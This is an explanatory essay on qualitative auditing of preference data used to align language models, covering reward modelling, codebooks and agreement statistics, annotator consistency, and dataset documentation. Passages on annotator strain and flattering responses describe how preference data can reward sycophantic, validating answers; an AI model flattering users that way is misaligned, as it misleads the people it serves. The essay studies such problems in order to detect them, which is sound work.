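# Qualitative methods for auditing the preference data used in AI alignment

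## What a preference dataset is and what a qualitative audit of it looks at

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and later training stages turn it into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. One of those later stages uses preference data. Each record, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred. That person or model is the annotator, and a collection of preference pairs is a preference dataset.

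Developers mostly judge preference datasets by training models on them and looking at benchmark scores. In a qualitative audit, someone reads and interprets the pairs, or the annotators' own accounts of their choices, and may then count what they find. The methods come from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to interpret interviews, diaries and open survey answers.

### From one pair to a trained model

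Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives two possible answers to the prompt "What is the capital of France?": "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator prefers the longer one. The record contains only the prompt, the two answers and this choice, with no reason for it. The annotator may have liked the extra facts or taken length as a sign of effort. The label also doesn't show whether the annotator checked the year.

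To learn from many such pairs, developers usually train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. In words, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Write r(A) for the score of the short answer and r(B) for the score of the long one:

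P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the reward model currently scores the short answer 1 and the long answer 2, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 for the label the annotator chose. Scores of 101 and 102 would give the same probability. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. For this pair the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the short answer, it would have been 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores more. Once the scores fit the labels reasonably well, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pair without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise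 the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

Either route reduces judgments about helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length to a single binary label, which loses much of the information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2026) notes that the annotator's culture and the interface also affect the label. Lambert adds that the preferred response is often only the better of the two on offer, and that both may be wrong.

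### How Anthropic collected the HH dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known public example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held open-ended conversations with language models. At each turn the interface showed two responses, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued from there.

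Bai and colleagues collected the two parts separately. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice or for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless part, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful output, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response. The other response therefore counts as preferred when a model is trained to be harmless. The batches that Bai and colleagues list add up to about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

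Bai and colleagues did not define harm for the workers and left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to their intuition, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser checking. They told workers that lying is not helpful, but workers still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

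Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues vetted these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter anyone by label quality. In a later comparison on about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this figure poor and suspect that the sample was harder than the test set as a whole.

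The 63% agreement between workers and researchers has at least two possible explanations. The workers may have been careless, or the two groups may have meant different things by "harmful", which nobody had defined. Finding out which requires reading the pairs, because more agreement statistics won't distinguish the two. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined the harmless part of the dataset and found that many of the preferred responses were themselves harmful. By then, more than 200 models had been trained on the dataset.

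Three other datasets come up repeatedly in this field. HelpSteer2, built at NVIDIA, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three annotators rated every response for helpfulness and four other qualities (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref as having about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could also call a tie. PRISM links the survey answers of 1,500 people from 75 countries to the ratings and written comments they gave on 8,011 conversations with 21 models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

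### How much of the labelling models now do

All four datasets rest on human judgment, but much newer preference data uses labels from models. The change goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but, for harmlessness, had a model choose between two responses using a written principle. The practice has since spread because model labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about a dollar or more, and a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

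Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and model labels for the leading commercial models; Lambert still described it as unknown in November 2026. Published recipes give more detail. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs. They verified a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled the rest using human-labelled examples as a guide. The second stage extended the labelling to tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation.

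Part of the preference data for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, has no annotator in the ordinary sense. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the data down into 125,000 pairs that set a large model's response against a very small model's, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. In the first group, the large model's response counts as preferred because of where it came from, without anyone comparing the two. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that a model learns more from the gap in quality between the two responses than from the quality of either one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's pairs for training.

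Synthetic data looks like the right choice for small projects on cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data and compared the resulting models. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and never matched it on summarization. But one widely used source of human data did much worse than another, even after the usual cleaning, so the value of human data at a given price depends on its source. Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a major advantage.

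When a model does the labeling, an auditor cannot interview the annotator about its background or working conditions, but the errors may be easier to spot. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent and more biased. A consistent bias will recur even in a modest sample of pairs, so a careful reader has a fair chance of noticing it.

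### What there is to read, and who reads it

An audit can draw on three kinds of material. The first is the pairs themselves. In the Paris example, a reader can see that the preferred answer is longer and contains a date that the prompt did not ask for, and can check the date. The reader cannot tell from the pair alone why the annotator chose that answer.

Written reasons, or rationales, come closer to that. An annotator might write "more informative", which rules out some explanations but leaves open whether the information was correct or even wanted. Few datasets include such text. PRISM includes something similar. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what was good, bad or missing, and the answers averaged 29 words. These comments cover the whole conversation, so an auditor cannot simply attach them to a single choice.

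Finally, an auditor can study annotators at work by asking them to think aloud as they choose, interviewing them, or recording what they open and how long they read. This can reveal behavior that isn't visible in the pair or the rationale, such as skimming the second response or guessing what the client wants. But outsiders who download a dataset seldom have access to its annotators, and annotators may choose differently when watched.

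In each case the auditor adds judgments to those of the annotators, and the two sets of judgments are easy to confuse. Here a coder is the person or model that later sorts pairs or rationales into categories for the audit. Crowdworkers were the annotators of the HH dataset, and the researchers themselves were the coders in the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, although the paper calls both groups "annotators".

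The distinction matters most when someone quotes an agreement figure. Zhang and colleagues report two for MultiPref, both on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators' agreement about which response was better was 0.27. Three of the researchers coded why annotators had disagreed, and their agreement with each other was 0.59. The researchers could therefore sort the disagreements with moderate consistency, even though the annotators differed a good deal in their preferences.

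### Codes, reliability and validity

A code is a category that a coder applies to a piece of text. A codebook lists the codes, each with a definition, rules for doubtful cases and examples. An entry that fits the Paris pair might read: *Unrequested detail. Apply when the preferred response contains factual information that the prompt did not ask for. Do not apply when the extra text only restates the answer. Example: the founding date of a city, in reply to a question about its name.*

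Reliability is the degree to which independent or repeated judgments of the same item agree. If two coders apply this entry to the same 100 pairs and mark mostly the same ones, the code is reliable. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of the result. Suppose the auditor concludes that annotators reward unrequested detail. Even if the coders agree on every pair, the conclusion could be false, because the rejected responses might contain just as much unrequested detail, or the detailed responses might also be more accurate. Similarly, annotators' labels may be highly repeatable but track length instead of helpfulness, the construct they are meant to measure.

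Raw agreement flatters coders, since two people who mark pairs at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the first coder applies the code to 60 of the 100 pairs and the second to 50. Both apply it to 45, and both leave it off 35. They agree on 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would apply it to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pairs and both would leave it off 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

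If each coder applies a rare code to 10 of 100 pairs, but never to the same ones, they still agree on the 80 pairs that neither marked. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. By the same formula, the 63% agreement for HH corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is one half.

Researchers often use a weighted kappa to measure agreement between ratings on a scale. The quadratic version, which Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2, gives a disagreement between 0 and 4 sixteen times the weight of one between 0 and 1. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, and is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing judgments, and can count near misses as partial agreement.

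An agreement coefficient may be high partly because the researchers discarded annotations that disagreed. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, partly because of clearer guidelines. But Wang and colleagues also used up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed best, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and finally dropped about a tenth of the samples because their ratings still differed too much. The published dataset leaves out around half of all the annotations. Zhang and colleagues went back to the individual annotations, including those from the high-disagreement samples, and found an agreement of 0.39, though they measured agreement on which response annotators preferred, which is a somewhat different quantity.

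## Deciding what the audit is meant to establish

An auditor has to decide what the audit should establish before choosing a sample or writing a codebook. Reading more pairs from the HH dataset will help to show that some of its preferred responses are harmful, but it will do little to show that workers misunderstood the word "harmful", because the pairs do not record how anyone understood it. The table lists four kinds of claim, with examples from the harmless part of HH. Only the example in the top row is an established finding; the others are invented.

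| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem exists in the data | Some preferred responses comply with a harmful request | One such pair, with a definition of the problem that other readers can apply | A low agreement score, which has many possible causes |
| How common the problem is | One preferred response in ten does so | A random sample from a stated set of pairs, coded by fixed rules | Striking examples, however many |
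| What annotators took the instruction to mean | Workers counted rudeness as harm | Annotators' explanations of the word, and their choices on pairs where its possible meanings favour different responses | High agreement, or the same labels on a second showing |
| What caused their choices | Workers picked a response because it was longer | An experiment that changes the suspected cause and nothing else | A pattern in the pairs, or an annotator's own explanation |

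### One example and a rate

Suppose an auditor searches the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part of HH for the word "explosive" and finds one in which the model explains how to build a bomb. That one example is enough to prove the dataset contains such a conversation. The auditor still learns almost nothing about how common such conversations are, because the search could have found this one whether there were one like it or ten thousand. Finding fifty more would only show that the rate is at least 0.12%.

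Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations (about 4,200) by hand and sorted them into three groups: acceptable (the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request), unhelpful (harmless only because the model failed to perform) and harmful. Every conversation had the same chance of selection, so they could use the share of harmful ones in the sample to estimate the share in the whole set, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

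The rate still doesn't show that workers made mistakes, since Chehbouni and colleagues say workers chose the harmful conversations only because the alternative was worse. To call a label an error, the auditor also has to read the rejected response and know what question the worker was trying to answer.

### Whether a label records a preference at all

Researchers have argued at length about how to combine the labels of annotators who disagree. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the annotators had preferences to combine. They place labels on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal and borrow four categories, each with its own test, from survey research and psychology.

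A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The auditor checks for them by showing the annotator the same item again later.

A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Auditors can test for this by rewording an item without changing its meaning and checking whether the annotator's answer changes.

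Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for example from haste or a misread scale. Swapping the two responses shows whether an annotator habitually picks the one on the left, and a high score for an obviously broken response suggests that the annotator didn't read it. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the responses are reordered. It should also fit the annotator's judgments on related items, so that someone who puts privacy first in one case tends to do so in others.

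For preference pairs, the repetition test is simple to score:

temporal consistency = repeated pairs with the same choice both times / all repeated pairs

An annotator who guesses will score about 0.5 on repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

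Few existing datasets contain such repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM. They found 683 cases where one participant had rated two very similar items. In 136 of these, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. But 70 of the 136 had the same prompt and different responses, and a rating task is meant to distinguish between responses. Requiring the same prompt, response and model left 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

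The 44 cases are good evidence that people sometimes score identical text very differently. They can't show how common this is, because the analysis left out identical items with similar scores. They may not even be repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM so that, after the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model together. A model answering "thank you" may well produce the same sentence twice, and the participant would then have had two sliders for one text. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. (The three scores for "Hi there!" must come from at least two turns.)

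The classification is also partly circular. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange, and used the answer to decide its category. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues then take this result as support for their categories.

Other evidence suggests more stability. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited it. However, endorsing one's own words is easier than repeating a judgment. When participants both rated and ranked the same four models in one session, the two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

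### What the inconsistency ratio measures

The most striking figures in the ICML paper come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Raters had no responses to compare, so it isn't a preference dataset in the sense used here, but the same question about stable judgments applies.

No participant saw a prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, using three language models and keeping only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they calculated:

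inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of that annotator's ratings in random groups of the same size

They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, one near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and one well above 1 as a sign of strong instability. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between ratio and mean rating was −0.65. The abstract reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

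The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal, the overall mean lies midway between them, and dropping the high-ratio half raises it by about 6.6 points. For the majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only low-ratio annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, and using only high-ratio annotators flipped 11. The total of 28, or 18.7%, is close to the headline figure, but no single filter produces all 28 changes. Some labels near the threshold would flip with any random half of the annotators, so the effect of the ratio itself is probably smaller still.

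A more basic problem is inferring unstable preferences from variation within a theme. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and in PluriHarms they do so by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, then selected 150 prompts, with no more than two from any seed. Human ratings followed the intended levels fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59.

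Suppose an annotator rates 150 prompts, five in each of 30 themes. Each theme has one prompt at each of five harm levels, and the annotator scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, as intended. The variance within each theme is 1,000. Random groups of five from the same 150 ratings have an average variance of about 805, because they sometimes contain the same score twice. The ratio of the first variance to the second is 1.24, which is on the unstable side of the scale even though the annotator made no errors. An annotator who gives every weapons prompt 90 and every office prompt 20 gets a ratio of zero, despite not distinguishing between prompts on the same theme.

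This could also explain part of the link with strictness. People who rate everything on a dangerous theme near the top of the scale will have high averages and little variation within that theme. Since all 100 participants rated the same prompts, an auditor could subtract each prompt's average rating before calculating the variance. This would remove the differences in harm that people generally recognise. Repeating some prompts would be better, because it would test stability directly.

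Ghafouri and colleagues tried the rewording test on seven pairs of similar PluriHarms prompts, three of which they judged equivalent in meaning. On those three, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That difference is hard to defend, but a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and participants as a group rated the override request 15 points higher. They may have been reacting to the wording, or may have seen sabotage in one request and recklessness in the other.

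### Consistent answers to a different question

An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every one of these tests. They will pick the more informative response again when they see the same pair a week later, when the prompt is reworded, and when the responses are swapped, and their choices will be consistent across topics. Their preference is genuine and stable, but it is for information. Another annotator may take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and be just as consistent.

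When the same question measures different things in different people, psychologists who design tests call it a failure of measurement invariance. If two annotators disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, but if they disagree because they value different things, training separate models for them might make sense.

Adding annotators won't necessarily reveal a problem with the labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They warn that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. They also distinguish five sources of trouble that look alike in the labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Each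 needs a different remedy. For example, more training may reduce errors but won't help if the item lacks the information needed to judge it.

Differential item functioning is a statistical check for items that people from different groups answer differently even though their answers are otherwise similar. It can reveal that two groups read a question differently, but it can't detect a misreading that everyone shares. To find a shared misreading, the auditor has to ask annotators how they interpret the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about this for the most thorough level of checking.

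Auditors can also learn more by showing annotators pairs of responses that separate the possible meanings of "helpful". For a user whose dog has just died, one response might list the stages of grief and the other offer comfort. The choice alone is ambiguous, because an annotator who values comfort could still think the list more useful. It is much more informative when the annotator also explains what "helpful" meant in this case.

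### Finding out what caused a choice

Reading examples of disagreement can suggest its causes but can't establish them. Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets to build their list of causes, which includes format and refusals. If annotators split over a bulleted answer and a plain one, format is a reasonable guess, but the two answers usually differ in content as well. Asking the annotators doesn't settle the question either, because people sometimes sincerely explain a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

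An experiment can show whether the layout of a labelling task changes the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, an early experiment of this kind on text labelling, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five layouts of one task. The workers had to decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In every layout, three workers labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets, using the same definitions. Workers who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. Those who went through their whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 33.5% as hate speech. Those who made the two passes in the opposite order marked 59.0% as offensive.

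Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the single-screen labels produced the least accurate model, at 77.2% against 79.2–80.2% for the others. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other four models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed with each other (0.86 or above). Annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, so the layout caused the shift in the labels, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the tweets. The percentages come from tweets and small classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for preference pairs.

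Later work tested preferences directly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes through a simple driving game. The points for moves, coins and reaching the goal stayed the same. Showing people a score for each route calculated by a particular rule, or training them to judge routes by that rule, brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had a clear effect in some settings but not in others. The participants compared routes, not chat responses, but the result gives an auditor good reason to record the exact question and screen that annotators saw.

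### Whose judgment the labels should carry

An auditor who knows how annotators read the question and why they chose as they did still needs a standard for calling a label wrong. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority* to help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

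Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators whose labels agreed with their own. Coyne puts Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) work in the evidence category because its workers followed their own understanding of those terms.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers means something different in each case. If the workers' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, the other 37% of labels are errors, and better instructions or different workers might fix them. If the labels are evidence about facts, such as whether a described poison would work, either side could be wrong and somebody has to check. If they are evidence about what the public considers harmful, the gap may show that the researchers' sense of harm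 differs from other people's. If the workers have authority, the researchers have no standing to correct them. The last two interpretations need a representative group, though, and the small group that produced most of the early HH data was not representative.

The same goes for quality control. NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer2 for agreement makes sense if each response has one right rating. In a dataset meant to represent a population, the same filter would discard part of the result. Filtering PluriHarms by inconsistency ratio would remove the more permissive half of the annotators, which is hard to justify if they were meant to represent the public. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to rate them as less harmful. Personal traits explained only about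 2% of the variance on their own, but a filter that favoured one of these groups would still shift the result.

Instructions sometimes reveal which role the developer had in mind. Coyne gives the examples "Which best fits company policy?" for extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for evidence about a community, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for authority. Many instructions ask only for the more helpful or less harmful response, so one annotator may apply what they take to be company policy while another votes for what they personally want. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement is often low. An auditor with access to annotators can ask whose standard they were applying. An auditor with neither that access nor a clear statement from the developer is safer reporting that 37% of labels differ from the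 researchers' own than calling 37% an error rate.

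## Using dataset documentation and earlier dataset audits

An auditor can't tell whether a label is an error without knowing what the developer asked the annotator to do, and the preference pairs rarely show this. The auditor should therefore collect the written records of how the dataset was made before reading any of the data. For example, an auditor who received the raw red-teaming choices from HH without the instruction to pick the *more* harmful response would wrongly conclude that the workers preferred harmful content, such as bomb-making advice.

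The table lists seven things to ask the developer for.

| What to obtain | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|
| Annotators' instructions, with revisions and dates | Which question the label answers, and so whether it is wrong |
| Recruitment, screening and pay | Whose judgment the labels represent, and whether annotators had reason to rush or to guess what the client wanted |
| Interface, including the order of responses and any option to call a tie | Whether annotators favoured a response or its position, and whether they had to choose when they had no preference |
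| Model and settings behind each response | Whether annotators reward a feature such as length, or a better model that happens to write at length |
| Aggregation rule | Whether the preferred response won by one vote, by all of them, or by a formula |
| Discarded items, with reasons | How much annotators disagreed, and how common a problem was before cleaning |
| Individual labels, with a code number for each annotator | Whether a pattern is general or comes from a few prolific people |

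The last row can change a finding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 preferred responses flatter the user. If one annotator labelled 200 of the pairs and accounts for 80 of the flattering choices, the rate is 40% for that person and 2.5% for everyone else. A published file without annotator ID numbers would show only the overall rate of 10%.

Pay can affect the validity of labels by changing which question annotators answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. It adds that workers tend to assume the client knows best, so they try to judge ambiguous items as the client would. If the client could reject work without paying, an auditor should be cautious about treating the labels as the workers' own opinions.

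### What the documentation frameworks cover

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for recording such facts, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. Creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who will maintain it. The questions also cover who collected the data, how much they earned, and whether the creators kept the raw version. Because the questions are meant to fit any dataset, from photographs to medical records, a creator could answer them all without mentioning details specific to preference data, such as which response appeared on the left or whether annotators could call a tie.

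Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed their data statements, also from 2018, for language data. A dataset's creators describe why they chose the texts, what variety of language the texts use, who wrote and annotated them, and the situation in which they arose. The description of annotators applies directly to preference data, but the description of writers fits badly because a model wrote both responses and has no age or native language. The model's name, version and sampling settings would be more useful.

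CrowdWorkSheets comes closest to what an auditor needs. Díaz and colleagues pose 25 questions covering the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of the labels, and release and maintenance. They ask for the exact instructions, how the developers tested the wording, how much annotators earned, and how individual answers relate to the released labels. A full answer on this last point would reveal the aggregation rule and probably most of what the developers discarded. The questions omit screen layout, time spent per item and the origin of the text, and they assume human annotators. When a model is the annotator, the auditor also needs to know its version, its exact prompt and whether the developer ran each pair in both orders.

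Díaz and colleagues demonstrate the form on an invented project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The imaginary developers screen out anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. Because they disclose this on the form, readers know not to treat high agreement on similar tweets as evidence of public opinion. An invented example is not evidence that real developers fill in the form this candidly.

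Developers often publish little documentation about their preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a study of five open preference datasets, finds that they often lack metadata, reasons for design choices and annotations of quality. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that technical reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give little or no detail about it.

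A datasheet requirement is also easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the data is sound. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates how open models are, gives one model partial credit for a datasheet because a public page describes its preference dataset, UltraFeedback. For a time, some of the worst responses in UltraFeedback had top scores.

### Recording the annotators' working conditions

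A completed CrowdWorkSheets form would describe the annotators and their pay, but not what state they were in by the end of a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that people under sustained strain, for example after hours of reading about abuse or suicide, start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

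Released datasets usually leave out what each annotator had read earlier, how long they spent on tasks, their breaks and workload, and what support was available to them. They often also leave out which tasks went to which annotator. Timestamps are often available, but annotator numbers are less reliably available.

The effect would persist in a large dataset. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a given response by δ, the overall probability moves by *f* × δ, however many labels are collected under the same conditions. With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it moves by 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fitted the new probability exactly would widen the score gap between the two responses by about 0.12.

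Shared working conditions would also make the shift hard to detect. If annotators work in groups of *n* and the judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgments shrinks by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% share rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, and a shift of three points is too small to distinguish from noise.

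Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration. They report no annotator data or pilot results, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking. Their planned pilot would put 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure how quickly and how strongly the responses validate the user. The pilot could show that the measures work but, as they acknowledge, not that tired or distressed annotators caused the result.

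For now the paper is most useful as a list of records to request. With annotator IDs, timestamps and the order of items, an auditor could compare each person's early and late choices within a session. This comparison would require the platform to assign prompts at random, because otherwise the later ones might be harder.

### Lessons from audits of web data

Even complete documentation describes what the developers believe they made. In *Quality at a Glance*, the best-known manual check of such beliefs, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 language-specific collections from five large datasets of text gathered automatically from the web. For each collection, a volunteer read a random sample of up to 100 lines and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. For translations, volunteers could also mark a line as incorrectly translated. Together,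 the 51 volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages.

In 87 of the 205 collections, fewer than half of the sampled lines were usable, and in 15 none were. Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language labels of a sixth dataset, where the "Zambian sign language" portion was English text paired with copies of itself.

These problems had escaped notice largely because the biggest languages dominate any overall figure. In the dataset mC4, the average share of correct lines is 72% if every language counts equally, but 93% if languages are weighted by size. More than 63% of mC4's lines come from eight large languages whose data is nearly perfect. Developers had also tested their models mostly on large languages. Overall figures for a preference dataset can mask a bad portion in the same way, so an auditor should report results separately for each source, language and type of task.

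The work was often quick. An English speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English sentences, while a volunteer using dictionaries and web searches to check an unfamiliar language could need two hours. On a subset of the CCAligned dataset, people who did not speak the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct, and 66% of the time when choosing among all six codes. On a subset of the OSCAR dataset, they agreed 98% of the time even with all six codes.

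Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people who don't speak a language can audit data in it. That conclusion holds for obvious failures. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry can see that a response stops halfway or ignores the prompt, but cannot tell whether a synthesis it describes would work.

Automatic cleaning was a poor substitute for reading the data. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the worst CCAligned collections with a language-identification model, the median share of text in the right language rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filtering also removed 77.5% of the good sentences.

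Abeba Birhane and colleagues have audited LAION, a family of datasets of images and captions from the web, in two ways. In 2021 they typed ordinary words into a search tool for LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and found pornography and racist stereotypes among the results. Like any keyword search, this didn't measure how common such content was. In 2023 they ran a hate-speech classifier over samples of captions and found that the rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in a version with two billion pairs than in LAION-400M. They also found that filtering by image did not remove all the hateful captions. Similarly, cleaning the responses in preference data does not clean the prompts.

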